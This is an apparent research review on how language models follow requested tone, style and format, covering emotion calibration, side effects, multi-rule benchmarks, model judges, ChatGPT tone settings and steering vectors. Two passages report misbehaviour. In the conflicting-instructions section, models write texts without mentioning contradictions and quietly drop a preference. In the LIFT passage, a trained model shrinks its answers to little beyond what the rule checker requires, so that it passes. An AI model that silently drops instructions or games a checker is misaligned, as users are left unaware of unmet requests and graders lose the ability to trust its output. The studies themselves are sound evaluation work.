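The paper is inconsistent about whether larger models do worse. According to its conclusion, size may hurt performance, but according to its discussion of the results, the error falls steadily as Llama 2 gets larger. Its table supports neither claim, since between the 7B and 70B versions the error rose for anger, happiness and formality and fell for the other two qualities. All of these models are now old, so the effect of size matters less than whether newer models still have the problem.

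### Right direction, wrong amount

Several studies from 2026 suggest that they do, although most tested small or inexpensive models and may understate what the best ones can do.

In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow two numbers between -1 and +1, one for how pleasant the emotion should be and one for how excited. They measured the gain, the slope of the emotion achieved against the emotion requested. A model that matched every request exactly would have a gain of 1. In the invented anger example, the requests rise by six levels and the answers by four, so the gain is 4/6, or 0.67.

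Llama's gain was 0.26 for pleasantness and 0.13 for excitement. A request for the maximum pleasantness of 1 produced only about 0.19. Yet the correlation between requested and achieved pleasantness was 0.94, because the model nearly always moved in the right direction. A test that measures only correlation or order would miss how far the output fell short of the request.

Kim and Khalid trace it to the training method. The original model writes several candidate responses, and training teaches the new version to prefer those closest to the target. But the most extreme candidate for each prompt averaged only about 0.22 for pleasantness, positive or negative, so there was rarely a very happy or very unhappy response to learn from. Covering the range of targets evenly and generating more candidates with more randomness raised the gain for pleasantness to 0.40 but hardly changed the gain for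 excitement. Given a headline about an autism breakthrough, the first version of the model called it "a very encouraging development", while the improved one began "I'm thrilled".

The true shortfall may be smaller. A separate model scored the emotion, and it was trained on mostly neutral texts, so it may rarely give scores near 1, even to ecstatic texts. A second scoring model gave the same result but could share this bias, and no human readers rated the texts.

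*SENSESHIFT* (2026) describes a small experiment that is closer to ordinary use, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote positive, negative and neutral story endings, with and without "very" in the request. Adding "very" made little difference to the sentiment scores, which rarely reached either extreme and leaned positive even for negative endings. The scores came from VADER, a program that relies on a list of emotional words, so it would miss sadness that a story conveys through events.

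Models can also overdo what they are asked for. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) asked three models for passages at five reading levels. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash hit the requested level 31.6% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast 21.1%. Passages for the two lowest levels were about two or three school grades too easy, and those for the two highest were about nine to twelve grades too hard. The percentages would fit a set of only 19 passages, but all three models showed the same pattern. They were much better at length, missing the requested word count by 7–12% on average.

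A consistent error is easier to correct than a random one. If a model always makes advanced passages too hard, the user can ask for a lower level. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem calibration and separates it from reachability, which is whether any available request would produce the desired result. The reading-level errors look like a calibration problem. Kim and Khalid's model seems to have a reachability problem as well, because the highest value its users could request was 1, and that produced 0.19. Cheng and colleagues tested several current models over multiple turns of dialogue and found them seldom fully controllable, even on simple tasks.

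### Side effects of a change in formality

A model can also change the requested quality by the right amount but change something else as well. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite news articles, Reddit posts, extracts from novels and television synopses. They scored each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and scaled each score from 0 to 1. Each text is then a point in a four-dimensional "goal space", and a request is a movement from one point to another.

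The steering error is the distance between the requested point and the one the model reached. Chang and colleagues divide it into two parts:

miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) / (size of the requested change)

side effects = (error at right angles to it) / (size of the actual change)

The paper's name for the second measure is orthogonality.

One example is an article about Natalia Kills, a singer whom New Zealand's *X Factor* had fired as a judge. The request was to make it "much more informal" and change nothing else. The reported errors imply a target of about 0.004 for formality:

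| Text | Reading difficulty | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.703 | 0.568 |
| Target | 0.703 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before special training | 0.703 | 0.568 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after special training | 0.970 | 0.000 |

Before training, the model returned the original article unchanged. Its output had no side effects, but its miscalibration was 1 because it made none of the requested change. The instruction to leave everything else alone may have encouraged the model to return the article as it was.

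After training, the model wrote that Kills was "just totally getting roasted on Twitter", and the formality was almost exactly right. But reading difficulty had increased by 0.267. The total change was √(0.267² + 0.568²) = 0.628, so the score for side effects was 0.267/0.628, or about 0.43.

The increase came from filler such as "like" and "you know", which lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade needed to read a text, adds 0.39 grades for each extra word per sentence, or 3.9 grades here. Shorter words lowered the score by 1.2, so the article went from grade 9.9 to 12.6. Few readers would find the chatty version nearly three grades harder, so this side effect may be mostly an artifact of the formula.

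The measure of formality has similar limits. It counts parts of speech: nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. "The idiots in management made a total mess of the budget" scores 91, above the top of the study's scale, which is 69. Chang and colleagues chose such formulas because anyone can check them, and they leave a fuller treatment of style to future work.

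In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing random points. Larger models generally had lower miscalibration, but side effects remained large in every family, including GPT-4.1. Llama's side-effect score was 0.718. Llama also did worse when a request went against a common association. Its error was 0.404 when reading difficulty and formality had to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when one had to rise and the other fall. Formal but simple prose is therefore harder for users to get than formal and difficult prose.

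More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but not side effects. Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out many rewrites and training favours those with a lower steering error. This covered only reading difficulty and formality. The averages for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
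| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

After training, the model was much better at changing texts by the right amount, and it no longer returned them unchanged, as it had for 13% of requests. Side effects did not improve, although their score before training was low partly because the model had left some texts unchanged.

The trained model could sometimes make text more formal without making it harder to read. When asked to make a Reddit post more formal and easier to read, the untrained model began its rewrite with "The aforementioned incident transpired last night" and raised the reading grade from 6.0 to 13.2. The trained model also chose more formal words but shortened the sentences, and the grade fell slightly to 5.8.

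Chang and colleagues also report that training almost eliminated the gap in side effects between requests that follow the usual association and requests that oppose it. The gap closed mostly because the score for requests that follow the association worsened, from 0.216 to 0.322. The score for opposing requests improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

### Two tones at once

Requests for two qualities can also interfere with each other. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked three models for five levels of humour, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness and formality. GPT-4.1 compared the texts in pairs, and the researchers used rank correlation to measure how closely the resulting order matched the requested one, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

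When a request specified the degree of only one quality, the outputs were usually in the right order. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored 1.00 for formality in stories. Adding a second quality sometimes lowered the score sharply. When the request also specified a level of persuasiveness, the score for humour in stories fell from 0.81 to 0.36 for Llama 3.2 11B, but only from 0.92 to 0.90 for Qwen3 14B. Gemma's score for clarity in stories fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when the request also specified politeness.

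The measure covers only order, so even the best scores could hide a shortfall like the one Kim and Khalid found. Labroo and colleagues also tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, and the differences between the three models suggest that interference isn't inevitable. But *From Instruction to Output* (2026), a survey of prompting, lists fine control of several qualities at once as a significant challenge. Many ordinary requests require such control, such as a request for a complaint that is firm, polite and brief.

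### Settings in ChatGPT

Some products let users choose a tone from a menu instead of describing it. OpenAI added four such settings to ChatGPT in December 2025, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported. They cover warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. Each can be set to "More", "Default" or "Less", according to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*.

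The settings solve part of the problem that Zhou and colleagues found. Users no longer have to discover which phrase works, because the company can test the wording on its own model. But the settings don't specify a fixed amount, because "more" means more than the default, which can change with each new model. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* calls the three options uninspiring and says sliders would have been better.

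OpenAI seems to have considered side effects. It explains on its page that less warmth should mean a more neutral tone with "the same response length and completeness", and its examples of job interview advice follow this rule. But the less warm example is also more formal. It begins, "Preparation should include company research", while the warm one opens with "You've got this" and mentions "a little prep". The example for less enthusiasm is almost as formal, and a reader would struggle to tell from the less warm and less enthusiastic examples which setting the user had changed.

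ChatGPT also has preset personalities, which combine several traits under one name. An OpenAI help page lists Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical as alternatives to the default. The Cynical personality is sarcastic and irreverent but "not hostile", so it would not suit someone who wants hostile criticism.

A personality mainly affects how ChatGPT talks to the user. The page says that when ChatGPT drafts an email, a social media post or a résumé, it follows the user's instructions and the context, and not necessarily the chosen personality. This is sensible, since someone who enjoys a sarcastic assistant may not want to send sarcastic emails to clients. So a user who wants help writing in their own tone still has to describe it or show examples.

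### Whether style fits on a few sliders

More precise sliders would still not capture every preference about tone. Two reviewers might both write emails of medium warmth, one with only neutral sentences and the other with several friendly paragraphs and a single cutting remark. A warmth slider would be set to the same position for both. It also could not express a rule such as "be harsh when the authors claim more than their data support", because the right position depends on the paper.

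In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that most systems of this kind let users adjust only qualities that a developer chose in advance. Their system instead builds controls from the user's own prompt. If the prompt asks for a funny blog post in three paragraphs with a table, the system turns "funny" into a slider, the number of paragraphs into a counter and the table into an on-off switch. Users can also select any other phrase and attach a control to it. To apply a slider, the system changes the probabilities of the words the model might write next.

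In their classification of preferences, format is a choice from a list or a yes-or-no decision, whereas tone can also be a matter of degree. This helps explain why the two cause different problems. A user may name the right tone and still get too much or too little of it.

In a 12-person study, participants came closer to target preferences with these controls than with prompts alone. They also found the controls easier to understand, partly because the system highlights the words each one has affected. But the user still has to think of "funny" before there can be a slider for it. *DimSteer* (2026) tries to remove this step by automatically finding possible style controls for each prompt. *Persona Dosing* (2026) calibrates steering vectors so that a user can request a trait at level 20 or 80, but the calibration applies to the average over many answers, so a single email could still be much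 warmer or colder than the user requested.

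## How well current models follow stated format and tone instructions

Most users don't have calibrated sliders for format and tone, so they write what they want in the prompt. Even if their wording leaves the model nothing to infer, it may still not do what they ask.

ChatGPT used to write em dashes even after users told it not to, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. The instruction was clear, so better wording would probably not have helped much. The model's tendency to use em dashes was too strong for a plain instruction to override. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now avoid them if users put the request in their custom instructions, a setting for standing requests. He called this a "small-but-happy win", as ARY News' *OpenAI finally lets users ban em dashes in ChatGPT custom instructions* reported. OpenAI itself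 claimed only that ChatGPT had become better at avoiding em dashes when instructed, according to heise online's *Sam Altman*.

### Rules for a program and rules for a judge

A program can check the em dash rule by searching for the character. It can also count words, find headers, or test whether a text is valid JSON, a format for structured data, and it gives the same result every time. No such program can reliably tell whether an email is warm or sarcastic, so benchmarks use a model to judge tone, as PLUME does. The model either answers a yes-or-no question about the text or scores it, and a score above some threshold counts as a pass.

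Benchmarks also separate format from style differently than the experiments on tweets and screenplays do. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of model judges, counts JSON, Markdown and bullet points as format. It counts tone, emotion and literary genre as style, and one of its style rules requires a diary entry that reads like a post on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media site. A request for a tweet would presumably be a style rule too. A benchmark's format score therefore mostly measures how well a model follows layout rules, and a model with a high score might still write poor screenplays.

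A program can check exactly whether a response follows certain rules, but a response can pass the check and still be useless. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on a standard set of program-checked rules. After 180 steps, the model earned full marks, but its median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. Some responses contained little more than the words the rules required.

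### Several rules at once

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, tested 14 models on both kinds of rule. Five were Claude and Gemini models, and the other nine were open models such as Qwen and Gemma. In each task, a simulated user talks to an assistant over several turns and adds rules along the way. The earlier replies are the same for every model. The model under test writes only the last one, which has to follow every rule so far:

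pass = *v*<sub>1</sub> × *v*<sub>2</sub> × … × *v*<sub>*k*</sub>

Each *v* is 1 if the response follows that rule and 0 if it doesn't, so a single miss fails the task.

The first set has 1,245 tasks, each with one to three rules that a program checks. The second has 1,471 tasks with an average of 6.8 requirements each, such as a tone, a persona or an audience. A judge checks about four fifths of these requirements, and a program checks the rest. To remove impossible tasks, the researchers kept only those that a strong model answered fully correctly at least once in eight attempts.

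One task from the first set asks for a poem about nature and love that includes "land", "river" and "forest" in quotation marks, each followed by an unquoted explanation. Two turns later, the user adds that every new sentence must start with the last word of the previous one. Finally, the user asks for a more timeless and elegant version without repeating either rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both. For example, one of its sentences ends with "light", and the next begins "Light falls upon". Claude Opus 4.6 followed the first rule but failed because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", a difference few readers would notice.

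These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | First set: rules followed | First set: tasks passed | Second set: requirements met | Second set: tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.6% | 48.4% | 92.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.5% | 36.2% | 92.3% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.9% | 31.5% | 94.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 42.7% | 28.8% | 91.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40.2% | 27.5% | 91.0% | 65.3% |
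| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 26.2% | 92.5% | 71.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.4% | 18.2% | 88.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.7% | 11.9% | 86.6% | 55.4% |

The 14 models averaged 37.5% on individual rules in the first set and 90.6% on requirements in the second. The two sets differ in more than format versus tone, so this gap doesn't show that models are much better at tone. Many of the program-checked rules are closer to puzzles than to anything a user would ask for. The hardest requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. The 12 Claude and open models failed it in all 369 attempts, and the two Gemini models succeeded in six of 62.

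Of the benchmark's seven families of rules, format was the easiest. Models followed format rules 53% of the time on average, ranging from about 32% for GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B to 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rules about sentences were the hardest, at 20%. The format family includes odd rules, such as the one about quoted words in the poem, so 53% probably understates how well models handle headers or bullet points.

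The second set has no separate score for tone. In one task, the model plays Pixel, a social media adviser whose knowledge ends in early 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept Pixel's playful, energetic tone but failed the task because it presented its advice as the latest for June 2024.

The models' ranking also depends on their settings. The Claude and Gemini models could reason before answering, but most of the open models could not. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5 27B passed 37.6% of the program-checked tasks, up from 22.3%, which would put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

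Occasional misses matter more for someone with several preferences. If a model follows each of four preferences in 90% of its emails, and the failures are independent, it follows all four in about 66% of them (0.9<sup>4</sup>). The real figure would probably be a little higher, because failures tend to occur in the same tasks. With three rules that a program could check, models followed all three about 6 percentage points more often than this calculation predicts.

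### Format, emotion and style in one test

Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, offer a closer comparison, because their rules are more ordinary and each kind has its own score. A simulated user changes topics and adds, alters or drops rules, and the conversation ends when the model fails three turns in a row. The format rules ask for JSON, HTML, XML, CSV or Markdown. The emotion rules ask for a happy, sad, neutral, angry, excited or frustrated text, and the style rules for formal or informal language or for the active or passive voice. The table shows how often ten models followed each kind:

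| Model | Format | Length | Emotion | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 80.4% | 86.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 87.5% | 80.2% | 92.1% | 83.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.5% | 70.0% | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 79.7% | 57.8% | 85.0% | 89.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 79.0% | 58.4% | 82.4% | 87.9% |
| Seed 1.6 | 75.2% | 67.9% | 83.4% | 79.9% |
| MiniMax M2 | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.4% | 81.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 71.8% | 60.4% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
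| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60.8% | 57.9% | 87.0% | 87.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.3% | 56.1% | 71.0% | 79.3% |
| Average | 75.3% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 85.1% |

On average, models score nine or ten points higher on emotion and style than on format, but the weaker models account for most of this gap. GPT-5 did best on format, and Gemini 3.0 Pro did better on format than on style. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the strongest models. Because they fail less often, their conversations last longer and accumulate more rules. GPT-5 averaged 19 turns, and Llama 4 Maverick averaged 8.

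Newer models follow some layout rules very well. Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, by asking them for documents on a given topic. Every leading model was close to perfect at following an outline of headers and using the right number of emojis. The models had more trouble with lists, tables and capitalisation.

The scope of a rule mattered more than the number of rules. When each rule applied to one section, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1, Kimi K3 0.95 and Claude Fable 5 0.88. When the rules applied to the whole text, the scores fell to 0.71, 0.84 and 0.65, although there were far fewer rules. Users' format and tone preferences usually apply to the whole text, so the lower scores may be more relevant. But most of the marks were for content, and none of the rules concerned tone.

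In *FireBench* (2026), a test based on business uses, none of 11 models scored above 75% overall, and formatting was a persistent problem. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) scores models on 21 separate rules. Every model it tested was almost perfect at "Use positive language", but Qwen3 scored 82% and DeepSeek-R1 77% on formatting, mainly because they often failed to put the body of the text into lists. Models tend to be positive without any instruction, so a high score on that rule is weak evidence that they can control their tone, and a request for harshness would be a better test.

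### Ability or a lenient judge

Tone scores could also be higher because the judge is lenient. In Jia and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 rates how well a text meets the request from 1 to 10, and anything above 6 passes. A text that should be angry can pass with a 7 even if it is too mild, while a JSON file with one missing bracket fails.

The tone scores also hardly separate strong models from weak ones. Format scores range from 55% to 89%, but style scores range only from 79% to 89%, and GPT-5's is lower than Mistral Large 3's. Nearly all the models may be good at style, or the test may be too easy. Favouritism doesn't seem to explain the scores, since GPT-4.1 gave no advantage to GPT-5, which comes from the same company.

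Xu and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses to measure how much the choice of judge matters. On average, models passed 68.1% of the tasks when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The ranking of the models barely changed from judge to judge.

The judges often disagreed about individual requirements, although the raw figures hide this. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 94.5% of the judged items. But about 90% of the items pass under any judge, so two judges would agree on roughly 85% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

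κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>) = (0.945 − 0.848) / (1 − 0.848) ≈ 0.64

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.64 is only moderate. The other two pairs of judges agreed even less.

Judges are much more reliable when the failure is obvious. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) had models write one answer that followed a rule and another that deliberately broke it. GPT-OSS 120B accepted only 0.7% of the answers that broke the rule and wrongly rejected 11.5% of those that followed it, so on clear cases it was, if anything, too strict. But the researchers had already removed rules that judges often disagreed on, such as "Write a creative response". An answer that was only half-heartedly sarcastic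 would also be harder to judge.

The high scores for tone therefore probably reflect a real ability to produce a recognisable version of a common tone, but they don't show that models are better at tone than at format. The nine-point gap between emotion and format is small enough that a stricter threshold might remove it. People would have to rate the tone of the same responses to settle the question. This is worth doing because the judge in Goldstein and colleagues' test had an F1 score of only 0.73 against human annotators, where 1 means no wrongly accepted or rejected answers, even though it was judging content, which should be easier to judge than tone.

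### The same rule in different words

Programs have one clear advantage over judges for research. If two instructions have exactly the same correct answers, any difference in the results must come from the wording. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, used this to test whether models respond to a rule or to its phrasing. They gave 13 models 100 short questions to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. These are the results for the 11 models in their main analysis, with *N* standing for the number:

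| Instruction | Answers with the right length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly *N* words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly *N* words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly *N* words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than *N* words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than *N* words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than *N*. | 28.9% |

In a second round, "Use no word count except *N*" did even worse, at 18.7%, while the plain instruction again scored about 49%.

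Negative phrasing is only part of the explanation, since the best instruction in the table is a double negative. Nine of the models were also tested with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly *N*", which contains no negative, and got the length right 36.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for the plain instruction. Putting the number near the end of the sentence may be part of the problem.

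Ambiguity doesn't explain the differences either. Five people agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than *N* words" requires exactly *N* words, but models scored 12 points lower with it than with the plain version.

The effect was smaller for a more forgiving rule. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, six models complied 89.4% of the time with a positive instruction and 80.6% of the time with an instruction to avoid other lengths. For JSON, the avoidance instruction did better, with 20.6% compliance compared with 13.1% for the positive one. Both rates are low because the whole response had to be valid JSON, so any introductory sentence would have made it invalid.

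The wording also changed which model looked best. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction but fifth with "Use no word count except *N*", and that wording reversed the order of 24% of model pairs. A benchmark with only one wording per rule partly measures how well each model handles that wording.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar dependence on phrasing for degrees of anger and formality. With tone, though, a different phrase may be a different request. "Be sharply critical" and "be scathing" could call for different emails, whereas a request for eight words means the same thing however it is phrased. A model that infers a preference correctly can therefore still word its description badly, so it makes sense to try another phrasing before concluding that the preference is wrong.

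### Long conversations and conflicting rules

A user may state a preference once and expect the model to follow it for the rest of the conversation. Xu and colleagues found no decline in how well models did this over conversations of four to ten turns, but Canaverde and colleagues found a decline over 50 turns. They collected 1,446 rules from real chats, including "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns", and left out rules that models follow by default.

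The average accuracy of 11 models fell by 26% by the last turn when the user gave a single rule in the first turn, and by 63% when the user gradually added two more. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with one rule but 40% when the rules accumulated. Most of the models were small or fairly old, so the strongest models may lose less accuracy. Accuracy returned to its initial level whenever the user replaced a rule with a new one, which suggests that repeating an instruction occasionally would help.

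Models often don't tell users when their instructions contradict each other. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added contradictions to otherwise reasonable requests, such as an email of exactly five sentences that must also have at least ten. When asked directly whether the instructions conflicted, GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet usually answered correctly. But when GPT-4o was only asked to write a text from instructions with one or two conflicts, it did so without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best but alerted the user in only 45% of cases.

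When a model ignores a preference, it may therefore have dropped it to satisfy another without saying so. This could easily happen to PLUME's forum-post user, who wants a tweet with headers and sub-headers. Conflicts involving tone are probably harder to notice because they are seldom so definite. The annotators in this study rewrote any conflict open to interpretation, such as a limit of 150 to 200 words combined with a request to be "brief".

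### Whether judges can recognise good writing

Deciding which of two sarcastic emails is better written is harder than recognising that they are sarcastic. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests this harder skill with 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Models wrote all the texts, and trained annotators scored each one from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. The test includes a pair only if the scores differed by at least one point and two of three annotators agreed on the better text. The researchers first removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors, so a judge could not succeed just by spotting mistakes.

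The test covers three kinds of judge. A standard reward model, which developers use to score responses during training, gives each text a number. A reasoning reward model writes out an analysis before it chooses. A general model, such as Gemini or Claude, is prompted to pick the better of two texts. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | Agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|
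| Four standard reward models, average | 52.7% |
| 14 general models, average | 53.9% |
| Three reasoning reward models, average | about 65% |
| Best reasoning reward model, English only | 81.8% |

The abstract compares 52.7%, an average over four models and two languages, with 81.8%, one model's result in one language. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two reasoning reward models scored between 50% and 63%. The fair comparison is therefore between about 53% and 65%, which is still a clear difference.

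Reasoning alone doesn't seem to help. OpenAI's o3, a general model that reasons at length, agreed with the annotators on only 48.1% of the English pairs. The best reward model was much smaller but was trained specifically to judge responses.

The results have some weaknesses. Two of the standard reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and the same English average, which looks like a copying error, so the 52.7% may be slightly off. The length of the preferred English texts also varied about three times as much as that of the rejected ones, although the researchers describe the pairs as matched for length. Some of the large differences between genres rest on few examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on scripts, but those percentages would fit samples of just 25 pairs of poems and 23 pairs of scripts.

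These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge quality better. Even a perfect judge of general quality might not predict what a particular user likes, since the annotators didn't always agree. A model judge can reasonably check whether an email is sharply critical, but its choice between two such emails is much weaker evidence of which one the user would send.

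## Steering a model's activations in place of describing a style

A model asked for a sarcastic email may write one that is only mildly sarcastic, and rewording the request doesn't always help. A steering vector might make the sarcasm stronger, or convey a style that the user can't describe.

### Making and using a steering vector

A steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations when its responses show a trait and when they don't, measured at one layer, or stage, of its computation. To find the vector for sarcasm, researchers have the model answer ordinary questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, sometimes with instructions to be sarcastic and sometimes with instructions not to be.

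Both sets of answers cover the same questions, so the subject matter should mostly cancel out and leave the sarcasm. When the model writes something new, the researchers add the vector *v* to its activations *h* at layer *l* for every token *t*:

*h*′<sub>*l,t*</sub> = *h*<sub>*l,t*</sub> + α*v*<sub>*l*</sub>

A larger α strengthens the trait but moves the activations further from those of normal writing, until the text becomes incoherent.

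*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with 1.4 million texts from three small models, steered towards 150 traits and topics. At low strengths, most texts lacked the trait. At high strengths, many no longer answered the question. For example, one reply about machine learning turned into a string of emojis. The success rate peaked between these extremes. The best strength varied greatly between traits and somewhat between prompts, so a setting that works for one email may be wrong for the next. Fan and colleagues could often predict the outcome from the model's activations during the first few tokens. Using these predictions, they found a working strength about 98% as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as much text.

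### Which traits steer well

Subbiah and colleagues tested 36 style traits from PLUME, including a few, such as bullet points, that are missing from the published list of nine users. They steered two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and say they cannot tell whether much larger models have the same limits.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions and instructions. The model being steered had to write the answers itself, because the vector is computed from that model's activations. GPT-4.1-mini then rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only answers that scored above 50 when the model was supposed to show the trait, or below 50 when it was supposed to avoid it.

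For each vector, they tested layers 16 and 20 at whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 on five questions. They chose the setting that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100, then adjusted the strength in steps of 0.1. GPT-4.1-mini also judged coherence. The main ranking uses the same judge and the same kind of questions as this tuning, so it shows steering at its best.

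These traits ranked near the top or bottom for both models:

| Among the ten best | Among the ten worst |
|---|---|
| Bullet points | Tweet |
| Step-by-step structure | Screenplay |
| Formal tone | Rhyme |
| Informal tone | Questions and answers |
| Rhetorical questions | Third person |
| Capitals for emphasis | Conditional expressions |

Steering toward emojis worked very well only in Qwen, and steering toward onomatopoeia only in Llama. When steering failed, Qwen's output tended to become incoherent, while Llama more often wrote normally without the trait. Sharp criticism and intense emotion are in neither column, so the good results for formal and informal language may not extend to every tone.

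The ranking uses the score of the steered text, not the improvement over unsteered text. A model that already likes bullet points could therefore score well with a useless vector. Fan and colleagues avoided this by leaving out cases where the unsteered text already had the trait, and their results for visible features were much worse. These are the success rates for vectors made by subtraction:

| Model | Surface features and layout | Tone and ways of explaining | Personas, topics and overall framing |
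|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 30% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 21% | 20% |

The rates are low partly because they are averages over every steering strength, including useless ones. The first group also contains some strict requests, such as exactly three bullet points, whereas Subbiah and colleagues only asked for bullets. The groups also don't separate format from tone. Rhyming couplets are in the first, a question-and-answer dialogue is in the second, and a Twitter post is in the third. Still, the results suggest that tone is easier to steer than precise layout rules, at least in very small models.

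### Whether a trait has to affect the whole text evenly

Subbiah and colleagues think the best traits match how the models usually write and affect the structure or style of the whole text. They think the worst traits are unconventional and affect some parts of the text more than others. Rhyme, for example, matters most at the end of a line.

This would explain the trouble with screenplays. A scene heading, a speaker's name and a line of dialogue each need their own wording and layout, but the vector pushes the model in the same direction throughout. A question-and-answer text also has to switch repeatedly between two kinds of sentence.

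Other traits don't fit the idea of evenness. Steering worked well for rhetorical questions and words in capitals, which appear only occasionally. It worked badly for third-person narrative, which affects sentences throughout a text, and for tweets, which have few parts that could need different treatment. The models' habits explain some of these exceptions, since chatbots often use bullets and seldom write tweets unprompted, but they don't explain the capitals, which chatbots rarely use for emphasis by default. Subbiah and colleagues did not test either explanation separately.

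Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) test this more directly in *Steer Like the LLM*. They ran the same response through a model with and without an instruction in the prompt, and compared the activations token by token. The instruction strongly affected some tokens, especially at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn towards or away from the requested trait, and had almost no effect on others. The effect was uneven even for sycophancy, which seems like a quality of the whole text. A model may therefore produce a trait unevenly even when the trait looks evenly spread to a reader.

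They then trained a version of steering that sets a different strength for each token:

*h*′<sub>*t*</sub> = *h*<sub>*t*</sub> + αλ(*h*<sub>*t*</sub>)*v*

The function λ sets the steering strength based on the current activation. The table shows how often four models followed 12 kinds of layout instruction, as checked by a program. In this test, the researchers trained the vectors instead of obtaining them by subtraction.

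| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 12% | 11% | 7% | 11% |
| One layer, same strength for every token | 12% | 11% | 19% | 13% |
| One layer, strength set for each token | 63% | 55% | 63% | 66% |
| All layers, same strength for every token | 62% | 37% | 69% | 50% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 73% | 67% | 62% | 86% |
| Instruction plus one layer, strength set for each token | 90% | 83% | 86% | 93% |

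When steering a single layer, varying the strength made a much larger difference for layout instructions than for personality traits such as sycophancy, where the score for Llama 3.2 3B rose from 72.5 to 89.6 out of 100 at the same level of coherence. This supports the view that steering at a constant strength suits tone better than layout. But the researchers tuned α for the personality traits and fixed it at 1 for the layout instructions, which may exaggerate the contrast.

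The fourth row is a problem for the evenness account because a constant push at every layer worked fairly well, and on Mistral it beat the version that varied by token. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers can redirect a constant push to the right places. Subbiah and colleagues applied each vector at a single layer, which may have caused some of their failures.

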